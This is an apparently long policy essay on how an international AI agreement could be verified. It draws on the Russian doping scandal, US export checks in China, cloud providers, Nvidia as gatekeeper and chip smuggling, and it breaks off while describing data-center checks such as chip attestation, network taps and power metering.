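Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow was supposed to catch Russian athletes who took banned drugs. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for international sport, had accredited it. Officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A bottle and enters the result in WADA's database, while the B bottle stays sealed in case a positive result needs to be confirmed.

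In 2016 WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate allegations that Russia had corrupted this process. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, concluded that the sports ministry, the national anti-doping agency, the laboratory and the FSB, Russia's security service, had conspired to hide doping between 2011 and 2015. He found that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part or benefited. Wilson of the Associated Press reported that they came from more than 30 sports.

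The simplest method was to report a positive result as negative. When an A sample tested positive, the laboratory told the deputy sports minister whose it was. According to the Citizens Commission's *Sample Swapping*, he replied "save" or "quarantine", and if he chose "save", the staff reported a negative result and changed the laboratory's records to match. McLaren found more than 500 positive results that the laboratory had reported as negative.

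This left the drugs in the stored urine samples. In September 2012 WADA asked the laboratory to send 67 of them to Lausanne. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, knew that ten of the athletes had been doping. He replaced or tampered with the urine in their A bottles but could not open the B bottles, which were designed to show tampering. The FSB then worked on the caps and first removed one in February 2013.

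A year later, when Russia hosted the Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed samples out of the secure part of the laboratory at night through a hole in the wall. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open. The staff poured out the urine, refilled the bottles with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier, and passed them back. After the Games, swapping samples became a monthly routine in Moscow.

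Insiders exposed the scheme. A German television documentary in December 2014 drew on the accounts of a former employee of the Russian anti-doping agency and his wife, a runner. Two weeks later, WADA visited the laboratory unannounced and took more than 3,500 samples. Rodchenkov later moved to the United States, and in May 2016 he described the Sochi operation to the *New York Times*.

Rodchenkov was a compromised witness, since he had developed a hard-to-detect mixture of steroids and had helped to run the cover-up. Other witnesses were afraid to talk, so McLaren looked for physical evidence. A toolmarks expert showed that someone could remove and replace the sample bottles' caps without leaving marks visible to an untrained person. McLaren's team then found scratches inside the caps of bottles from twelve Sochi medal winners. Eight samples contained too much or too little salt to be a healthy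 person's urine, and two samples from players on the women's ice hockey team contained male DNA.

This evidence was stronger for the scheme than for any individual athlete's guilt. McLaren did not judge whether the evidence against any one athlete was sufficient, and in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the penalties of 28 Russians who had competed in Sochi. Verifying an AI agreement should be easier in this respect, because it only requires showing that the state broke the agreement, not what each engineer knew.

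WADA had withdrawn the laboratory's accreditation and suspended the Russian anti-doping agency, and British officials supervised testing in Russia for a time. But McLaren never got the laboratory's computer data, and Russian investigators had sealed its sample store. In September 2018 WADA lifted the agency's suspension on condition that Russia hand over the data by the end of the year. Russia turned away WADA's team in December but let it copy the data in January 2019.

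A whistleblower had given WADA another copy of the database in 2017. When WADA's experts compared the two copies, they found that someone had deleted or altered evidence of positive tests, in some cases shortly before the handover. Someone had also inserted fake messages that made it look as if Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. In December 2019 WADA banned Russia's name and flag from major championships for four years, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport later cut the ban to two. Without the whistleblower's copy, WADA would have found it much harder to show what was missing.

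### American inspectors in China

BIS, the US export-control office, sends officers abroad to check whether buyers are using American goods as they promised. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that officers ask for invoices, air waybills and customs declarations, and to see the item itself or evidence of what happened to it. The officers are American, but in China they cannot visit a company without the government's cooperation. In *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement, said China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022.

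On October 7, 2022, Axelrod introduced a policy with two deadlines. If a government does not enable a check within 60 days of a request, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which adds paperwork and ends the company's access to license exemptions. If the check is still incomplete after another 60 days, BIS may move the company to the more restrictive Entity List. A company can therefore be listed because of its government's conduct. The accompanying rule, quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, acknowledges that a company may be listed because of circumstances "outside of its own control".

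BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List the same day. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second 60 days started immediately for everyone on the list, so the deadline fell in early December. One of the 31 was Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory, according to JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*.

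China began to cooperate. Shepardson of Reuters reported that BIS removed 25 of 28 organizations from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022. BIS removed another 27 Chinese organizations in August 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). Axelrod told Congress that BIS had completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after the policy began, a record. Kurland (2024), his deputy, testified that BIS had added 63 parties to the list in 2023, including 31 in China. These are probably the same 31, since the government's 2023 fiscal year began on October 1, 2022.

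Axelrod credited the new policy but also said China had been more helpful since its coronavirus lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). Both probably helped. China kept most of its restrictions until December 2022, so reopening alone doesn't easily explain the checks in the weeks before then, which came just before the deadline.

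Russia reacted differently. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russia was already under sweeping sanctions, so its companies had little American trade left to protect. BIS also added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List in December 2022, but said it did so because the company might supply other blacklisted firms. Once a company is on the Entity List, the threat of listing no longer gives its government a reason to admit inspectors.

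BIS checks very little, even with China's cooperation. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted the checks that BIS ordered on goods already shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks ordered | Roughly one check per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
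| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |

The checks ordered before 2023 may be consistent with Axelrod's statement, because some were in Hong Kong and others may have waited in the backlog. The number of checks almost quadrupled in the first year of the policy and then fell by about a quarter. BIS chooses shipments that look risky, so the ratios understate its chances of catching a violation, but those chances are still very low.

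BIS also neglected some of the checks it had ordered. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in its files, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 other cases, BIS had failed to add a Chinese party to an internal watch list after an unsatisfactory check. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the audit. The host state did not contribute to these failures, and an AI verifier with too few staff could easily repeat them.

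Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, states that tolerate evasion risk a lower status under American export controls. It is too early to know whether this will change any government's behavior.

### What carries over to computing

These cases support independent measurement, especially when the verifier has evidence that the state can no longer alter. WADA learned more from sample bottles in Lausanne than from those in Moscow, and it detected the altered database because it had an older copy. The equivalent for a data center would be a measurement that is sent abroad, or put beyond the operator's ability to change, before anyone decides to hide something.

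Iraq showed that measurement at declared sites is not enough. Baker and colleagues similarly say that a verifier for AI has to check that declared computing work is what the state says it is, that known data centers are doing no other work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Customer screening addresses only part of the first two tasks.

The evidence that penalizing a government for refusing inspections works is weaker, because it comes mainly from China's response to one policy. China may have concluded that visits to commercial buyers revealed little of importance. A government protecting a secret AI project would have much more to lose from an inspection, and might accept the blacklisting of several companies to prevent one.

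Insiders helped to expose violations in both Iraq and Russia, but a verifier cannot rely on having one. Rodchenkov spoke only after he had left Russia, and the Iraqi defector only after Iraq had lost a war. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as relatively ready to use, but consider their effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

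The comparison with nuclear material is weak in two ways. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so any undeclared stock is alarming, whereas AI chips are in ordinary use all over the world. Also, even an accurate count of chips shows only how much computing a state could do, not what it did. Uranium enrichment is a slightly closer comparison, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is.

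Software also leaves no material trace. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years, and the International Olympic Committee caught at least 11 Russians by retesting urine samples from the 2012 London Games that had originally passed. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another building before erasing the machines and renting them out again the next day. The buildings and chips are hard to hide, but once the work is done, the best evidence of it may be logs that the operator controls, which are more like the Moscow laboratory's database than its urine bottles.

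Iraq's enrichment program went undetected for most of a decade, and the Russian scheme ran for about three years before the documentary. Inspectors could still act on what they found, because Iraq had not finished a bomb and sports officials could take medals back. But once other people have copies of a finished AI model, nobody can reliably take it back.

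## Can foreign clouds and chip suppliers act as gatekeepers instead?

A government can silence the companies it governs, so a verifier would prefer a gatekeeper outside that government's control. American companies run most of the large international clouds, and Nvidia, also American, designs the chips that most leading AI developers want. If one of these companies supplied the computing power for a forbidden project, the government behind the project might be unable to stop the company from disclosing it.

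How much control a foreign cloud company or chip supplier has depends on who owns the machines and where they are located. In the table, "violator" means a government that breaks the agreement.

| Arrangement | Who can compel the provider? | Who can see the work? | Who can cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic cloud at home | The violator | The provider, as far as the violator allows | The violator |
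| Foreign-owned cloud on the violator's territory | The violator, through local staff and buildings; the home state, through head office | Head office, if it runs the site itself | Head office, until the violator takes over the site |
| Violator rents from a cloud abroad | The host state and the provider's home state | The provider sees the amount of computing, rarely the content | The provider, the host state and the home state; sometimes the supplier state |
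| Violator buys foreign chips for its own site | The violator compels the operator; the supplier state compels the vendor | The operator; the vendor sees little after delivery | The violator; the vendor can only refuse more chips and service |

A domestic cloud at home offers the verifier no outside gatekeeper except the chip vendor. The other arrangements give outsiders more of a hold.

### A foreign cloud on the violator's territory

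Suppose Microsoft owned a data center in a country that was breaking the agreement. The host government could order local staff to lend it ten thousand chips and keep it secret. But if Microsoft's head office managed the machines remotely, its engineers would see that ten thousand chips were no longer available to rent. The US government could then require Microsoft to explain why.

Microsoft and Amazon rely on Chinese companies to operate their clouds in China. 21Vianet, for example, operates Microsoft's Azure there. A Chinese agency could make its demands of the operator, so for a verifier, foreign clouds in China are little better than domestic ones.

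A government can also limit a foreign provider by contract. In 2021 Israel hired Google and Amazon to supply cloud services to its ministries, security services and armed forces, in a deal known as Project Nimbus. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call published details from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of the contract, according to The Wire. The contract reportedly bars the companies from restricting how Israeli agencies use their services. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's account of the findings, the companies cannot suspend or withdraw access even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

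Another reported term covers foreign court orders that require Google to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell Israel. According to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, the company would have to send Israel a payment whose size indicated which country had made the demand. Israel would therefore find out if the US government secretly used Google to check on an Israeli project. Google and Amazon have denied evading any legal obligations, and it is not publicly known whether either has made such a payment. If the reports are accurate, a foreign provider could discover a violation and be unable to stop it without breaching its contract.

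The host state can also seize the site. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary then told its staff to disregard instructions from the Dutch head office. The episode showed how quickly the owner or head office of a multinational can lose control of part of the company, though it did not involve AI computing.

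If a government seized a foreign-owned data center, the owner could block the accounts it manages remotely. Engineers at the site could then wipe the machines and install other software, which might delay a project by weeks. But the owner would know about the seizure at once, and its home state could tell the verifier. A foreign-owned cloud is therefore more useful for alerting the verifier than for stopping the work, and a violator with any alternative would avoid it.

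### What Microsoft could and could not see

A violator has much less power over a provider abroad. In the best-documented case of a cloud company acting against a foreign government customer, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense in 2025.

Employees and the press had raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. In May 2025 the company announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported, or how customers used its software on their own servers.

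On August 6 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's files. They found evidence that Israel's defense ministry had been using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on September 25 that this evidence supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report and that the company had disabled the services concerned.

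Microsoft could cut off a foreign government within weeks, and the government apparently could not prevent it. But Microsoft was much worse at detecting the problem, and its first review had found no violation even though the data was stored on its own machines. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources outside the company who had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

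The cutoff may also have achieved little. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. An agency that lost its machines during a training run could similarly load its last saved copy of the model onto other machines, if it could find enough of them.

The summary also promises a review of how Microsoft handles security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with a clearance from the customer's government may be legally barred from telling head office what that customer is doing.

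### Renting on the scale of a frontier project

Chinese companies already rent enough computing power abroad to matter to an AI agreement. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* relays a *Financial Times* report that Tencent is the only user of a data center near Osaka owned by the Japanese company Datasection. Tencent has access to a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100. A Blackwell B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit work, so 15,000 of them come close to the computing power of 38,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

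Datasection will not name its customer, and a Tokyo company reportedly acts as intermediary. Datasection can end the contract if US rules change, which gives the US government influence over a Japanese company's dealings with a Chinese one. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Tencent also has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. Deals of this size generally need a license under the US rule of November 2026.

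Foreign clouds can expose only the projects that governments choose to run on them. Suppose the verifier sees a 20% chance that a state is cheating, that one cheating state in ten would use a foreign cloud, and that foreign clouds miss 30% of violations. Clean reports from all of them would lower the verifier's estimate only to about 19%. They would lower it much more for a country without large data centers of its own, because that country would be more likely to need a foreign cloud to cheat. Foreign clouds could therefore help enforce an agreement against most of the world's governments, but they would do little against the United States or China.

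### Nvidia as a gatekeeper

Nvidia has little direct contact with the people who rent its chips, but it decides whose orders to fill. On November 3, 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told clouds to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The condition applied worldwide but only to new contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

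Other outlets could confirm very little. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Nvidia's sales and regional teams reportedly gave the instructions without written notice (The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* carried the Reuters account). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story to AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Most reports apply the 51% to services, but TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* applies it to revenue. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites The Information's report that the condition is non-binding guidance for now. Nvidia probably did issue some instruction of this kind, but there is no good evidence yet that the company enforces it.

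Even with strict enforcement, a verifier would not know what anyone is computing. If the limit applied to capacity, a cloud with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to a single Chinese customer, which is enough for a frontier training run. Nvidia could also drop the condition as quietly as it introduced it.

Some of Nvidia's other measures are closer to customer screening. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has cut the number of approved buyers in Asia by more than half this year and now requires tracking software from Southeast Asian providers that want to become official partners.

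Nvidia has much less control over chips that a government has bought for its own site. It can refuse repairs and future orders, but it says its tracking software has no "kill switch" (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). Nvidia describes the software as "customer-installed" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, so a customer with something to hide could presumably choose not to install it, unless Nvidia made it a condition of further sales.

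Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to build a remote shutdown. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that a US bill to track exported chips had added to China's concerns. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and no public evidence of one has emerged. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off a rival country's chips to enforce an AI agreement could also do so in a trade dispute.

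China has since limited its own purchases. Washington now licenses the more powerful H200 for export to China, but by November 2026 about 600,000 of these chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. Beijing has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, The Vanguard USA reports. These restrictions weaken a threat to withhold chips from China.

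### Chips that reach China anyway

Restricted chips also reach China without Nvidia's approval. In November 2026, Bloomberg used loan documents to trace Blackwell hardware to a data center in Shanghai (republished in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). One company had offered a rack containing 72 of the chips as collateral. Another had described a Blackwell server to a leasing firm wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency. At least one part of the local state therefore had reason to know that restricted hardware was in the country.

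Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, which left very little time to find out who owned it. C4ADS (2026), an American research organization, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. The company denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the Shanghai site.

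There is no reliable public count of the restricted chips in China. In mid-2025 US officials estimated about 25,000, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). That July the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth had arrived in about three months. A server with eight B200s sold for $420,000 to $490,000 on the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Spent entirely on these servers, $1 billion would have bought 16,000 to 19,000 chips.

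Those figures are more than a year old and probably too low now. The Vanguard USA reports that US prosecutors have since charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. C4ADS found far smaller amounts in public records, including 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought over about six months. It counted only chips named in the documents, however, and thinks its totals are almost certainly too low.

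In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* linked them to China Telecom, but Lava warned that the machines might be outside China and that the finding did not prove an export violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

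Nvidia replied that diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent" and called it a drop in the bucket. It also noted that tens of millions of its chips were in service in approved countries. That percentage may be low enough for a company concerned about its sales, but for an AI agreement, the absolute number of diverted chips matters. Half of one percent of 20 million chips would be 100,000, and a forbidden training run might need fewer than 50,000.

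Chips already in China also keep working even if the supplier stops selling. Nvidia says it does not repair restricted chips, but about half a dozen Chinese firms offer to repair H100s, according to a Reuters report cited in Elektroniktidningen's *Kina bygger datacenter för förbjudna chips*. If other countries banned exports after discovering a violation, the violator could finish its project with the chips it already had.

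### How much China makes for itself

China is also becoming less dependent on foreign chips. The research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

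The *Financial Times* puts China's domestic supply for the whole year at up to 3.5 million chips, of which Huawei is expected to provide 1.6 million. Tom's Hardware's article on the rental crackdown says factories abroad make about a million of these, but its *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* treats all 3.5 million as made in China. The more cautious estimate of Chinese production is therefore about 2.5 million. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites a higher forecast by the research firm TrendForce that 5 million high-end AI chips will ship in China this year, but that figure probably includes imports.

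These totals count a weak chip the same as a strong one. Huawei's Eric Xu concedes that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones and that his company cannot meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, according to the title of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, mostly use domestic chips to run finished models, according to Inc. Russia.

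A government can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and a good network. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one data center in Inner Mongolia. Even if each chip did only a quarter of the work of an H100, together they would match 40,000 H100s, enough for a frontier training run. By the cautious estimate of Chinese production, 160,000 chips are about 6% of this year's output. The state could divert that many to a secret project if it was willing to leave some commercial customers short.

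Other countries still have some influence over this production because Chinese chip factories use foreign equipment. Tighter controls on equipment could slow the growth of output but would not remove the chips already made. Tom's Hardware reports that supply could more than double next year. If it does, foreign suppliers will have much less leverage to support an agreement that takes several years to negotiate than one signed today.

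### When the supplier is the violator

The United States is the most important supplier state, but it is also home to several of the leading AI developers and could itself break an agreement. Its export controls are not designed to detect its own violations. When a company applies for a license to export AI chips, BIS considers who the parties are and whether the chips might be diverted to China or used for advanced AI or military purposes (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The Pentagon does not need an export license to rent chips in Virginia. An American violation would most likely take place on a domestic cloud, under a classified contract that prevents the provider from disclosing it.

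In theory, other countries could act as gatekeepers for the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But Taiwan depends on American military support and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so China would be unwise to rely on either to cut off an American project. Even if one did, the chips already in American data centers would keep working.

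If American firms were the only gatekeepers, China would have to accept checks by companies under US jurisdiction while nobody checked the US government. China could demand that Chinese companies check the US government in return, but the United States would be very unlikely to put its most sensitive AI work on the cloud of Alibaba, which a White House memo has accused of helping the Chinese military.

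China would have reason to refuse American gatekeepers even if another country's firms screened the United States. An American cloud provider knows which customers are expanding and when, and US law can compel it to give that information to intelligence agencies.

An American gatekeeper might also cut off service for reasons unrelated to the agreement. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The title of Computer Weekly's *Microsoft's ICC email block reignites European data sovereignty concerns* suggests that the report still renewed doubts about American providers in Europe, where most governments are US allies.

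If an American supplier stopped deliveries, Beijing could not easily tell whether the supplier was enforcing the agreement or following a new trade policy, because American policy has changed repeatedly. The United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, reopened them in July, allowed licensed sales of the stronger H200 in January 2026 and restricted remote access in November. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes January's developments as "mixed signals" about what Washington wants. Xu says that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide which products the country can have.

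Israel is a close US ally, yet it reportedly insisted on a contract that stopped American companies from cutting off its service. China has more reason to distrust those companies and is better able to do without them.

Negotiators could instead appoint gatekeepers from several countries, so that no single government controlled them all. This would make it harder for a state to rent computing power abroad for a forbidden project. But the United States and China can both run such projects on their own territory without involving a foreign gatekeeper.

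## How could known data centers be checked without trusting the host state?

If neither the cloud provider nor the chip supplier can vouch for a state, the verifier needs evidence from the data center itself, such as records from the chips, copies of the traffic between them or measurements of their power use. The host state controls the building, and its employees or contractors may run the machines. Scher and Thiergart therefore plan for a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating the checks, has the skills of the world's best intelligence services, and can take its own chips apart at any time.

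They also warn against judging what a state could do by what companies do today. Companies may choose a method only because it saves money, but a state with something to hide could accept the extra cost of spreading a training run over many smaller sites. A verifier may therefore have to watch data centers with as few as about 5,000 chips.

Verification can be worthwhile without making cheating impossible. Scher and Thiergart want it to make violations many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times, a 90-day run would take almost 25 years.

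### The four things a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues start from a declaration, in which states or companies report their large AI clusters and what they used them for. The verifier then has to establish four things:

1. The operator really did the work it declared.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. No undeclared data center, or scattered collection of chips, is large enough for a violation.

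A state could break an agreement in four main ways. It could declare a weather simulation but train a language model. It could truthfully declare a training run that used forbidden biological data and hope that nobody noticed. It could leave some of a cluster's work out of its declaration, or build a cluster that it never declared. If the verifier can rule out all four, no large violation is left.

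A cheating state will pick the weakest of these points, just as it would pick the most obedient cloud provider. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier has a 90% chance of catching either a false declaration or declared work that breaks the rules, an 80% chance of catching extra work at a known site, and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. The state would therefore use a hidden site, so the verifier's overall chance of catching it is about 20%, and better sensors at the known sites would not raise that chance.

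Baker and colleagues mention two exceptions to this weakest-part rule. The safest way to cheat may be too expensive, which would lead the state to choose a riskier one. The state could also combine several violations that are each too small to count. Negotiators could guard against such combinations by setting the limit for each kind of violation at, say, half the overall limit.

All the checks except the search for hidden sites can take place at known data centers. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers for them: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between the chips, and sensors combined with re-running some of the declared work. Ideally, any one layer would be enough on its own. A state could interfere with any of them through whoever designs, manufactures or possesses a device, or whoever holds its cryptographic keys.

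### Security features inside the chips

In principle, AI chips could record their own work. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure:

1. When a chip starts up, a feature known as secure boot lets it load only approved system software.
2. The operator loads a job and declares whether it involves training a model or running one, and where the model and data will be in memory.
3. The approved software compares the declaration with the code and data. It then issues a certificate stating, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data.
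4. The chip signs the certificate with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The verifier can check the signature without knowing the key.
5. The chip keeps a count of its certificates, so that the operator cannot quietly delete one.

The verifier may also want to test the finished model, for instance to see whether it would help someone build a biological weapon, but the operator will not want to hand it over. Confidential Computing, which uses sealed areas in chips such as the H100, could let the verifier test the model without receiving it. Both sides approve a test program in advance, and the verifier receives only a short result, such as pass or fail.

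This layer gives the verifier the most direct view of the work, but it also requires the most trust in the chip vendor. Nvidia or Huawei might agree to add a hidden weakness for its government even if no law clearly required it.

The vendor normally also decides which system software a chip will accept, because it holds the key that approves updates. If the verifier does not trust the vendor, it has to revoke the vendor's authority and take it over. The host state might then fear that a foreign body could shut down its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any step that could disable chips.

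The chips also stay in the operator's possession, so their security has to withstand an owner determined to break it. Past security features have often failed against much weaker attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Vendors can fix some flaws with a software update, but usually not those in the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

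### Taps on the network

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. The verifier has a say in who designs and makes them, and engineers can add them to chips already in use. A network tap, for example, copies data as it passes through a cable. The thousands of chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so their traffic reveals a lot about the work. The taps would save random samples of this traffic, and the verifier would check whether the samples fit the declaration.

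A tap close to the chip captures the most information but is the hardest to build. Links between individual chips carry around a terabyte a second and often use the vendor's own technology, so engineers would have to redesign some of the data center's most advanced equipment to tap them. Links between servers carry about a tenth as much data and are easier to tap, but they reveal less. A tap that saved everything on one of these links would still fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds.

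If the chips encrypt their traffic, the operator has to share the keys, at least with machines that both sides control. In 2025, Baker and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to show from samples of this traffic that a cluster had run only the declared program.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing the taps on the links between the data center and the outside world. Their device computes a hash of the data that passes through, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but can't be used to recover it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator must keep the data. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the two sides check whether the declared work explains it.

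If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one. A busy data center needs no more checks than a quiet one. If a state rewrote its records afterwards, as someone did with the Moscow laboratory's database, the records would no longer match the hashes.

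The design also addresses who makes the device, because the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters divide the light in a fiber, so the host state can see everything sent to the verifier and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The verifier can watch the host state's components in the same way. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can control the result.

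So far the device has only been designed and simulated in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other companies have built equipment with some of the same functions at that speed, though. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't show directly what the chips had computed. It also works only if inspectors can make sure the data has no other way out.

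Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic between chips instead of analyzing it. An operator might divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This probably requires only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. It suits data centers whose owners say they only run finished models, because it would make large-scale training impractical.

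### Power meters and repeated work

Sensors, such as power meters, are simpler than taps. A power meter can show how long a group of chips was active and how much electricity it used, but not whether the resulting model was legal. Baker and colleagues therefore combine sensors with checks of the declared work.

During training, the operator periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next. If the result is close enough to the operator's, the declaration is probably accurate for that interval. The verifier then adds up the computing that all the declared work required and compares the total with what the sensors recorded.

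The two sides would run the test on a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that they secure together. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so the host state cannot falsify the test. The host state controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so the verifier cannot remove the model. The cluster can take in a lot of data but release only a small, agreed amount.

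Rerunning a computation may not produce exactly the same numbers, because tiny rounding differences build up. If the verifier tolerates large differences, a false record may pass. This problem may be getting easier to solve, since Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's results exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. But researchers have done only limited experiments on whether an operator could fake a convincing record of training that never happened.

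It is also hard to convert electricity into operations. Depending on the work and the software, a chip may achieve less than 1% of its peak speed or around 90%. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The verifier can assume that the operator worked efficiently, estimate the number of operations from the power readings, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. If it assumes efficiency, then

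chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × highest realistic share of the peak)

The verifier subtracts the result from the chip-hours that the sensors recorded. Any that remain could have gone into undeclared work.

### What a 3% error could hide

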